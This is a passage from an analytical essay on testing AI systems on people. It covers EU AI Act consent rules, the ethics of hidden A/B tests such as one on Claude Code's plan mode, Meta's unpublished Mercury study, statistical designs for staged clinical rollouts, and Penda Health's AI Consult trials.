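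Only law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement. If asking people for consent would make the test impossible, the provider may proceed without it, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on them, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. The surest way to avoid negative effects is to keep the system's output away from the officers who decide what to do.

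Article 60 does not waive consent for low-risk studies or for studies in which consent would distort the sample. A letter and a chance to opt out, as in Sweden's breast screening trial, would not satisfy it. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies consent and the other guarantees by the possible effects of such tests on individuals. The definition of a participant covers any person who "participates" in the test. It is unclear whether that includes a patient whose doctor consults an assistant, so a careful vendor would ask both the doctor and the patient for consent.

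The time limit also restricts what a provider can learn. A ten-month staged rollout would need the extension, and no test under Article 60 could measure a loss of diagnostic skill that takes two years to appear.

Until amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it now extends to high-risk AI in regulated products, and member states may also allow tests in fields such as aviation and machinery. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, requires consent in those fields too, but drops the condition that staff can reverse the system's decisions. Existing law on testing medical devices still applies, as does any ethics review that EU or national law requires, so the vendor of a clinical assistant may need several sets of permissions.

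### When launching is easier than testing

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives for the testing framework. The amendments left that date alone but postponed most of the duties that come with launching a high-risk system. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For 16 months, then, a company needs each applicant's consent to test hiring software before launch but can launch the same software without it. The AI Act's demands on such a company compare as follows:

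| | Test before launch | Launch before 2 December 2027 | Launch from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from each person | Yes | No | No |
| An authority's approval of a plan | Yes, though silence can count | No | No |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six | None | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requirements on risk, data and human oversight | The test helps to check them | No | Yes |

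A company that launches a system today still has some legal duties. The Act bans certain practices, and data protection and discrimination law apply as usual. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't cover the transparency duties of companies whose systems interact directly with people. None of these rules requires a company to find out whether its hiring software rejects good applicants.

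Companies that launch early also keep their advantage after the deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its provider substantially modifies it later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose two companies finish similar hiring tools in early 2027. One launches immediately, while the other tests with consenting applicants for a year and launches in early 2028. The company that tested first has to satisfy the testing rules and then the launch rules, but its competitor may never have to satisfy either.

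A company could try to avoid Article 60 by calling its test a launch. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts research and testing before a launch, but not tests in real-world conditions. Once a product is on sale, though, Article 60 no longer applies, and the company may compare versions of it by A/B test. So it could sell the tool to a few employers first and call them early customers. It could also argue that no system is legally high-risk yet because the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems, but that argument looks weak, since Article 60 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

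The Act therefore puts its special burden on exposing people to a system before launch, not on random assignment itself. That will make sense once launched systems have to meet safety requirements that an untested system may not meet. Until then, the Act burdens testing a system on people before launch more than launching it, when it should do the reverse. The Commission has one chance to reduce this difference, in the template it must publish by September 2027 for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after launch. The template could recommend adding customers in random order where some must wait anyway.

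### Accepting the terms of service

Where no research rules apply, a company may cite its terms of service as users' consent to an experiment. This consent is very weak, even from the few who read the terms. Someone who accepted them when she opened her account in 2022 can't have understood a test that the company thought of in 2026, and she can usually refuse the test only by giving up the product.

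Anthropic's subscription terms, for example, let the company change features from time to time. A customer who accepts that clause does not learn from it that the company may assign her a version at random, how long the test will last, what the company will record about her or how to leave. Article 61 would require a provider to cover all of these points.

Such a clause does have some moral weight. Meyer's argument applies only if the deployer is free to give either version to everyone, and a contract that permits ordinary changes helps establish that freedom. A company can therefore defend a low-risk test of two honest page layouts without pretending that anyone consented to it. The clause would not excuse testing medical advice that the company knew to be worse, because no reasonable customer would take "change features" to include that.

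Terms also bind only the person who accepted them. If a vendor tests two ways of ranking job applicants, the employer may have signed a contract with the vendor, but an applicant who loses an interview has not. The same is true of a patient whose doctor uses the assistant. In these cases the vendor should at least tell its customer about the test, so that someone with a duty to the applicant or patient can object.

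### The Claude Code experiment

In March 2026, a developer complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026). Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it describes its proposed changes and waits for the user's approval before writing any code. The developer had found that Anthropic was experimentally varying the length of those plans without visible warning.

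AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* describes four variants, named null, trim, cut and cap, which shortened the plans by increasing amounts. In the cap variant, Claude Code could write no more than 40 lines and had to leave out background and prose paragraphs. The software recorded the plan's length, the user's variant and whether the user approved the plan. Users got no notice and could not opt out, even if they paid $200 a month.

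By the five steps of Meyer's argument, the random assignment was not the problem. Anthropic could have given everyone longer or shorter plans, and it wasn't obvious which would serve users better. A short plan takes less time to read and uses less of a subscriber's allowance, but it gives the user less to check. AI Productivity objects that the plan is a user's main way to control the tool, and infers that Anthropic wanted to know whether users approve shorter plans faster.

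If the company measured only the approval rate, the result could have misled it. Suppose 10 plans in every 100 contain a serious mistake. With long plans, users catch eight of the ten mistakes and wrongly reject five good plans, so they approve 87. With short plans, they catch only three mistakes and still reject five good plans, so they approve 92. The five extra approvals are all plans with serious mistakes. A better test would also count how often users later undid the work or found faults in it.

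The article proposes making plan length a setting. That would respect the preferences of programmers, many of whom know what they need. But someone still has to choose the default, and the choices of users who change it don't show which plans lead to better code. Anthropic had a reasonable case for comparing plan lengths but a much weaker one for hiding the comparison, since users could already see how long their plans were and telling them about the test would have done little to distort the results.

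A large company can't practically notify customers of every test. In the online discussion of the complaint, one anonymous commenter estimated that a big technology firm runs about 10,000 experiments at once. But the company could publish a list of tests that change how a tool works and offer one switch that keeps a customer on the same version. If 5% of customers used the switch, the results would describe the other 95%, which is good enough for choosing a default. If half used it, the company would lose information about those customers but learn how much they value a stable tool.

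Another commenter pointed out that hidden tests ruin customers' own attempts to evaluate a product. Suppose that in the 40 clinics the ordinary assistant prevents 20 return visits per 1,000 patients, and the vendor quietly gives half the doctors a shortened version that prevents only 10. The hospital group will measure an average effect of 15, which is wrong for both versions. If the vendor starts its test halfway through the rollout, the assistant will seem to get worse as more clinics join. The group should require the vendor either to suspend its own tests during the trial or to disclose which doctors received which version.

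### Who would review company tests?

Tom Beauchamp, who helped write the learning health system framework, had earlier set out four principles of medical ethics with James Childress: respect people's autonomy, treat them fairly, avoid harming them and benefit them. Some ethicists now want companies to apply these principles to A/B tests.

On autonomy, they distinguish changes that users can see from changes to the underlying algorithms. A user can notice a new button, but she can't tell that a social network has begun to rank posts by how many years they will keep her on the site rather than by what she will like. They would therefore prioritize informed consent for hidden changes. This goes too far as a general rule, since many hidden changes only speed up a search, and constant requests would teach people to agree without reading. A change in what the system is optimized for is a better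 reason to ask for consent.

On this view, a test is unfair when clear evidence already shows that one version is better for users, and fairness also requires the company to check the results for different groups before it adopts the winner. To avoid harm, these ethicists would screen out vulnerable people, including children. That protects children only if the company also keeps the new version away from them after the test. If a company leaves teenagers out of its test and then launches the winner to everyone, teenagers will use the product before the company knows how it affects them. Including teenagers in the test, with extra safeguards and a very small first group, would protect them better.

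Microsoft and Meta have set up internal review boards, but employees who judge their employer's experiments have a conflict of interest, and university committees are often too slow for product tests. A mixed board of employees and outsiders is a sensible compromise. One version of the proposal would let the internal members approve a test alone if the outsiders take too long. That would give the company a reason to send the outsiders their documents late, so a delay should lead to automatic approval only for low-risk tests.

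No board could study every test. If a company has 10,000 tests running at any time and each lasts two weeks, it starts 260,000 a year. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 24 people full time. A short questionnaire could pick out the tests that may affect health, money, legal rights or a person's control over an AI system, which would probably include the Claude Code test. If 1% of tests met that description, the board would have 50 a week to consider.

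Software can now also choose the variants and shift users between them without a person approving each step. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn that such autonomous experiments carry additional risks and that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to them. A board can't review variants that don't exist yet, but it can approve limits on what the software may try and what it may optimise, and it can require that a named person be able to halt the experiment. That person's bonus should not depend on the product's revenue.

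### Does a duty to test include a duty to publish?

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began the sort of study that Meyer thought Facebook owed its users. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to learn what happens when people stop using Facebook. The results became public in November 2025 through court filings in a lawsuit by US school districts. According to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings.

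According to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it has long done research and taken action to protect teenagers. Some people inside the company attributed the findings to a "media narrative" about Facebook, while an employee insisted that the findings were valid.

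Meta's objection could be correct. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes people unhappy may expect to feel better and then report that they do. But Meta's scientists could have foreseen this problem before they began, and they could have reduced it in a second study by asking a control group to give up another app, so that both groups expected a benefit. A company that finds a flaw like this should still publish the results with a warning or run a better study.

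Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which documents to quote and Meta opposed unsealing them, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Jeff Horwitz, Reuters, 2025). The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's item of the same title. One week without Facebook would not have measured that harm by itself, but legislators asking about it would have wanted to see the result.

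A senior Meta data analyst has defended keeping such work private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports his testimony in Tennessee that a famous leak had shown him how people would misinterpret and misrepresent user research. A stronger version of his argument is that a company that publishes bad news about its product gives evidence to everyone who wants to sue it, which it could avoid by never doing the research. Publication also draws public attention to experiments, as Facebook discovered in 2014, while thousands of unpublished tests pass without complaint. If the law required companies to publish but not to test, the safest course for many would be to stop testing.

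That is a good argument against requiring companies to publish without also requiring them to test. It doesn't justify requiring tests without publication, because users would bear the burden of the tests while only the company learned from them. Publishing selectively can also be worse than publishing nothing. If a company runs 20 studies of a feature that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to find an effect. By publishing only the favourable studies, the company can make a useless product look good without falsifying any data.

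The duty to publish should therefore cover findings that users would need to protect themselves, such as effects on health, safety or money, but not results such as which button colour won. Companies could register the more serious studies before starting them, as medical researchers do, so that outsiders can see when a study has ended without a result. Article 60 partly meets this need by requiring the provider to tell the national authority if it suspends or ends a test, and to report the final outcome. But the public may never see that report, and the article would not cover a study like Mercury, of a product already on the market.

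The hospital group doesn't have to wait for a change in the law. Besides securing the right to publish, it can use its contract to require the vendor to register any study that involves the 40 clinics and to let the group keep collecting data on return visits if the vendor ends the study early.

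## How a rollout is assigned, widened and stopped

The hospital group's right to collect data is useful only if its rollout can produce an answer. Before any of its 40 clinics gets the assistant, the group has to decide what to assign at random, how many patients to expose at first, when to add clinics and what would make it stop the rollout. As before, the group can train staff at only four clinics a month. Suppose also that each clinic sees 500 patients a month and that 10% of them make a return visit.

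### Choosing the unit

The group could randomize by patient, doctor, clinic or region. Randomizing by patient gives the most precise comparison but would fail here, as it did with NYU Langone's flu alerts, because the same staff would treat patients in both arms. Randomizing by doctor mostly avoids this problem, unless colleagues share tips or cover for one another. Randomizing by clinic keeps colleagues in the same arm. Randomizing by region also keeps the specialists they refer patients to in that arm, but a group with four regions would have only two in each arm. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, say that researchers must randomize whole groups when they can't cleanly limit an algorithm to particular members. Clinics are therefore the natural choice for the assistant.

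Larger units need more patients, because people who share a doctor or a clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. A trial with m patients in each cluster has to multiply its sample by the design effect to be as precise as a trial that randomizes individuals:

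design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If clusters don't differ at all, ρ is 0 and the trial needs no extra patients. If everyone in a cluster always had the same outcome, ρ would be 1, and 90 patients in one cluster would provide no more information than one patient.

If a trial randomizes doctors and counts 90 patients for each, with an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually. Randomizing patients would require about 3,200 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in return visits from 10% to 8%. Randomizing doctors would raise that to about 6,100 patients, or 68 doctors, in each arm.

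Assigning the assistant by clinic makes the problem much worse. At a 10% return rate, even a ρ of 0.01 means that clinics' rates typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points. If 20 clinics use the assistant for two months and each sees 1,000 patients, the design effect is about 11, so their 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Waiting longer hardly helps, because 20 clinics can never provide more information than 20/0.01 = 2,000 independent patients would, however many patients they see. The group therefore needs either more clinics or a design that also compares each clinic's results with and without the assistant.

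### Drawing the order

The stepped-wedge design, which UW Health used for its AI scribe, compares clinics with each other and with their own earlier results. Every clinic starts without the system, a few switch at regular intervals in random order, and the trial ends when all of them have it. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, this design is more efficient than an ordinary cluster trial because researchers compare results within clusters. If a clinic always has a high return rate, the rate is high both before and after the switch, so researchers don't mistake it for an effect of the system.

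The group should draw lots for all 40 places at once, before anyone starts training. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses investigators who considered randomizing the order of hospital wards but decided against it for ethical and logistical reasons. Such reasons can be good, but they rarely apply to every clinic, so the group can fix a few dates and still draw lots for the rest.

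The design's main weakness is that changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the system. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* points out that the control data come, on average, from earlier dates than the data on the new system. Suppose the group records one month of data before any clinic has the assistant, then adds it to four clinics a month for ten months. Patients seen without the assistant will have come, on average, four months earlier than patients seen with it. If return visits are falling by 0.2 points a month for unrelated reasons, a simple comparison will show a 0.8-point improvement even if the assistant has no effect.

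The usual remedy is to compare clinics within the same month. In month five, 20 clinics have the assistant and 20 don't, so a change that affects all clinics equally can't explain a difference between them, though a flu outbreak in one city could still cause one. A national Swedish trial of new criteria for diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy, *Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden*, aligned other important clinical policies in advance to limit such disturbances. Doctors may also get better at using the assistant. By month eight, some clinics have had it for seven months and others have just begun, so the group should estimate the effect separately for new and experienced clinics.

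The Swedish protocol describes the design as particularly beneficial when the intervention is likely to do more good than harm. A deployer that is unsure of this shouldn't promise the system to everyone. The hospital group can publish the order in which clinics will get the system but make each step depend on the results so far. If it stops after month five, it can still compare 20 clinics that have the system with 20 that don't.

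### The first four clinics

The group can begin with a shadow deployment, in which the assistant reads real notes but doctors don't see its advice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses. Reviewers can look for dangerous recommendations before any doctor acts on one. If the assistant produces a warning too serious to withhold, someone should pass it on. A shadow deployment can't show whether doctors will trust the assistant too much or ignore it.

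The four clinics drawn for month one then switch it on for about 2,000 patients. Wilder and Zhou recommend using a pilot to find out whether a system is workable and what goes wrong, not to measure its benefit. Luck and ordinary differences between clinics could easily move the return rate at four clinics by three points in either direction, so only a very large effect would stand out. If managers want their most experienced clinic to go first because its staff will notice faults, they can leave that clinic out of the comparison.

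Software developers call a small first release a canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers who change a language model's instructions to send 5–10% of traffic to the new version at first and monitor it for 24 to 48 hours. Two days is long enough to catch slow responses and crashes, but not return visits that happen up to two weeks later. The hospital group should check for technical faults every day and assess return visits only for patients whose two weeks have passed.

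The group should also write down beforehand the limits that would pause or stop the rollout. If one patient's details appear in another's record, it might switch the assistant off everywhere at once. If the assistant's advice may have contributed to a death, the group might pause the rollout until an outside doctor has reviewed the case. If return visits rise, it might only stop new clinics from joining. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that riskier changes face stricter limits, and that the level of risk determine who can reverse them. The group needs a named person who can switch the assistant off at night, though this won't undo prescriptions that doctors have already written.

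### Looking at the results more than once

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 5%. This threshold limits false alarms to 5% only if the analyst tests the data once. If the assistant has no effect and the group tests the data at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Five separate trials would give a 23% chance, but the chance is lower here because each test includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

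Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson showed doctors that ten looks raise the false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

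Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both groups had the same 30% chance of success. After 143 people per group, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a gap of 11 percentage points with a p-value of 0.042. A team that stopped there would have reported an effect that didn't exist. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 people, but only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212.

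Sequential methods prevent this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Ciolino and colleagues compare three standard sets of limits for a trial with five looks:

| Method | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | Below 0.016 | Below 0.016 |
| Peto | Below 0.001 | Below 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Extremely small at first, then gradually less strict | Below about 0.04 |

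O'Brien–Fleming limits suit most rollouts, because early results are the least stable and the last test is almost as sensitive as a single test at the end would be. They also require only a slightly larger maximum sample. In simulated A/B tests with one early look, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that it rose from 500 to at most 519. If the group can't fix the dates of its looks, it can use an alpha-spending function, which sets in advance how much of the 5% false alarm risk the group may use by the time any given share of the data is in.

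A software company that wants to watch its results continuously can use e-values, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies to medical trials. An e-value is the current fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the assistant makes no difference, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The company can therefore stop whenever the e-value reaches 20, but it usually needs more data than it would with a few planned looks.

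### Stopping for harm and stopping for benefit

The group should need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Wrongly pausing a useful assistant loses some time, but wrongly ending the trial because the assistant looks helpful may give all 40 clinics a harmful tool and remove the control group that would have revealed the mistake.

*A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial*, a protocol for testing hydroxychloroquine and two other treatments, set a much stricter limit for benefit than for serious side effects. At the first of three checks, the limit was 4.33 standard errors for benefit and 2.37 for serious side effects. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance adds to an estimate. By chance alone, a useless treatment would pass the benefit limit at that check in about one in 130,000 trials, and a harmless one would pass the harm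 limit in about one in 110. The researchers accepted the looser limit for harm because they weren't trying to prove definitively that the drugs were harmful.

Some harms justify stopping before a trial reaches a formal limit. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined, because some showed signs of serious liver trouble. A Brazilian trial of a stroke procedure stopped for benefit after 174 of 690 patients had completed follow-up, when its p-value of 0.004 fell below the preset limit of 0.0125. Researchers can also stop for futility, when a trial is unlikely to find a worthwhile difference. A trial of intensive glucose control after strokes ended this way after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients. Outcomes were good for 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard control.

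An independent board usually makes these recommendations. Ciolino and colleagues advise the board to treat the limits as guides, weigh side effects against benefits, and keep early results from the research team. The hospital group should follow that advice, since its managers chose the assistant and may want it to succeed. Doctors at the waiting clinics shouldn't see early results either, because a good first month, even if due to chance, could lead them to seek out chatbots on their own.

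### Widening the release

Many companies widen a release on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a seven-day phased release of each update. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that sets the size of each stage from the results so far. The deployer chooses a loss budget, which is the largest total harm it will accept during the test, and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. For each stage, the loss is:

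loss = sum, over everyone given the new version, of (outcome without it − outcome with it)

Here a higher outcome is better. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the new version, so the algorithm estimates the loss by comparing people who have it with people who don't. It then includes as many people in the next stage as it can while keeping the chance that the total loss exceeds the allowed amount below a set limit. To keep the overall chance under 5% across ten stages, it can allow about 0.5% at each. It stops widening at half of the users, where the comparison is most precise.

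In a simplified version, the hospital group might accept at most 60 extra return visits and consider 30 extra per 1,000 patients the worst plausible effect. It could then expose 2,000 patients, which is four clinics for a month. If their results reduce the worst plausible effect to 10 per 1,000, the total could rise to 6,000 patients, enough for the first four clinics to continue for another month while four more join.

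In most of their simulations, Li and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, and the algorithm exceeded it only about 1.2% of the time. The algorithm failed when the new version became steadily worse, because it estimates the next stage's effects from earlier stages. An assistant that slowly weakened doctors' skills could cause the same failure. The algorithm also assumes that people's outcomes don't affect one another, so the group would have to adapt it for patients who share a clinic.

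A deployer that never names a figure still accepts some level of harm, though a budget of 60 extra return visits may sound callous. The paper reconstructs a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where staff had chosen the schedule without a specific budget, and finds that it roughly matched the schedule the algorithm would have chosen with one. Patients' representatives can challenge a written figure more easily than an unstated one. Because the budget lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, the group also needs separate limits for deaths and for patients at special risk.

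### Keeping a control group and deciding

A deployer can keep a control group even after the main release. *Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (2026) describes a company that moved users to a rebuilt app in phases but kept a permanent holdout group that never got the new version. Other users could volunteer for the new app or switch back to the old one, so they made a poor comparison group.

A permanent holdout is reasonable for a redesigned app but not for a medical tool that turns out to work. The hospital group could instead have the last four clinics in the draw wait a few extra months, with an end date and a rule for giving them the assistant sooner if it proves valuable.

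The group should also decide in advance what it will do if the result is unclear. The estimate might be 8 fewer return visits per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval running from 18 fewer to 2 more. That doesn't prove a benefit, but it makes a large harm unlikely. Keeping the assistant would be sensible if it is cheap and saves doctors time, but perhaps not if it costs as much as ten nurses. If managers choose their standard after seeing the figures, they can justify either decision. Wilder and Zhou recommend publicly registering the outcomes and the method of analysis before a trial starts, and the group could register its decision rule at the same time.

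### Harms too rare to measure

A clean first month provides less reassurance about rare harms than it seems to. If a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If the first 2,000 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 2,000. The 40 clinics see 240,000 patients a year, so at that rate the assistant would seriously harm 360 of them.

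Detecting a small rise in a harm that already occurs takes far more people. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new version raises that share by a tenth, to 0.165%. A common shortcut gives the number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d:

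n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985/0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million

The fuller formula gives 1.10 million users in each arm. A company as large as OpenAI can enroll that many, but one with 100,000 per arm could reliably detect only a rise of about a third.

The 0.15% is the share of users who have such conversations, not the share whom ChatGPT harms. If people trusted a new version more, more of them might have these conversations and get better help, so a rise wouldn't by itself be a bad sign. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures these events can shift the figures considerably. If its software wrongly flagged as many users as it correctly flagged, the false alarms would increase the number of people needed to detect the same rise to about 2.1 million in each arm.

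A deployer therefore can't rely on the comparison alone. OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because a model is likely to respond badly to them. Such tests can expose a fault before release, but their failure rates don't show how often the fault will occur among ordinary users. The hospital group could also count near misses, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches, because they are more common than injuries. It should investigate each serious case individually, since a doctor may be able to trace an injury to the assistant's advice without waiting for a statistical difference.

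### What can spoil the comparison

**One arm can affect the other.** If the assistant leads doctors to refer more patients to the group's only heart specialist, patients from the control clinics will wait longer and have worse outcomes, which makes the assistant look better than it is. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a similar problem. When a more aggressive spending algorithm shares advertisers' budgets with the old one, it can appear to use more of them, even if the old one would have spent everything on its own. The remedy is to split each budget and run two separate markets. The hospital group could likewise reserve a share of the specialist's appointments for each arm. Doctors in different clinics could still exchange tips, however, and randomizing by region would leave too few units. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference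 in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) offers a method for weighing such biases against statistical noise and the cost of running each design.

**Some effects appear only at full scale.** Suppose the specialist can see 100 extra patients a month and each clinic with the assistant refers five more. The specialist can handle the 20 extra patients from four clinics, but forty clinics would add 200, and the queue would grow for everyone. A group with several regions, each with its own specialist, could randomly give the assistant to a quarter of the clinics in some regions and three quarters in others, then see whether patients fare differently as the share rises. It would still have to guess what happens at 100%, so it should keep tracking waiting times after the full launch.

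**The outcome may arrive late.** Perhaps 10% of patients in each arm eventually return, but the assistant reminds doctors to ask them back sooner. After one week, the group might count 80 return visits per 1,000 patients with the assistant and 40 without. After two weeks, it would count 100 in each arm. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, developed a way to monitor such results continuously, even when people join at different times. At each date, their method estimates how the total so far would have differed if everyone had been in one arm instead of the other. They warn that the better arm may depend on how long one waits, so an early lead isn't a good reason to declare a winner. The group still has to choose a follow-up period long enough for the outcome it cares about, and the clinics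 it holds back can help it measure slower effects.

**The model may change during the trial.** A new model in month six would make the results harder to interpret, as a hidden test by the vendor would. The simplest remedy is a contract that freezes the version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes testing every changed version as a new candidate. But a ten-month freeze may keep patients on an inferior model and produce results for software that the vendor no longer sells. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* reports a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let models change under the trial's supervision.

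The hospital group could combine the two approaches by accepting updates only on fixed dates and recording which version each doctor used. For each update, the group would randomly choose half the clinics that already have the assistant to get the new version first. It could then compare the new version with the old one, and both with the clinics still waiting for the assistant. With fewer clinics in each comparison, the group could detect only larger differences. Urgent safety fixes should go to every clinic at once, even if that spoils the comparisons.

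Updates are especially hard to judge when the vendor makes them in response to changing conditions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions are then still shifting during the comparison, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version. For example, a model retrained on notes from a severe flu season may predict flu too often in spring. A side-by-side comparison during the outbreak could make the new version look better than the old one, so the group should continue the comparison after the outbreak ends.

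## What a trial can miss: an AI medical assistant and a chatbot update

A deployer can randomize properly, include enough people and still reach the wrong conclusion, because a trial only detects differences in what it measures. Two deployments of OpenAI's GPT-4o show why the choice of measure matters. In Kenya, researchers tested an AI assistant for clinicians twice, first by rating the clinicians' notes and then by following their patients. OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT by checking whether users liked it.

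### Better notes at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often have no senior doctor to ask. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes in the background. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but still makes every decision.

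From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It randomized within each clinic because the clinics serve different kinds of patients (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The study covered 39,849 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 doctors checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

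The doctors could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Suppose an officer asks every mother whether her child has been vomiting, but records the answer only when the software prompts her. With AI Consult, her notes improve but the children's care stays the same. This is most likely to happen with errors in taking the patient's history, which fell the most, by 32%. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes. OpenAI's own models rated the notes too, half of which an AI had already corrected. By the models' ratings, treatment errors fell by 19% to 22%, compared with 13% by the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to improve it.

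The notes probably did reflect some improvement in care, since the doctors also found fewer wrong medicines and fewer incorrect main diagnoses. But the study measured the tool together with a lot of coaching. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. A hospital that only installs the software shouldn't expect the same result. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16 minutes compared with 13 without it.

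Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, so the calls provided only limited evidence. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, but its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) openly reported the weak patient results and announced that a trial of patient outcomes was already under way.

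Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the control group to see which alerts those clinicians would have received, and this part of the study was harder to defend. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Nobody can know whether a visible alert would have saved this patient. An infant in the AI group also died, after red alerts that the clinician may not have seen. Nearly half of visits triggered a red alert, so showing all of them to the control group would have ended the comparison, but Penda could have shown the most urgent ones to clinicians in both groups.

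### The same tool, judged by patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended. The trial randomly assigned 52 of the 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients with written consent. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' officers had the tool.

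| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
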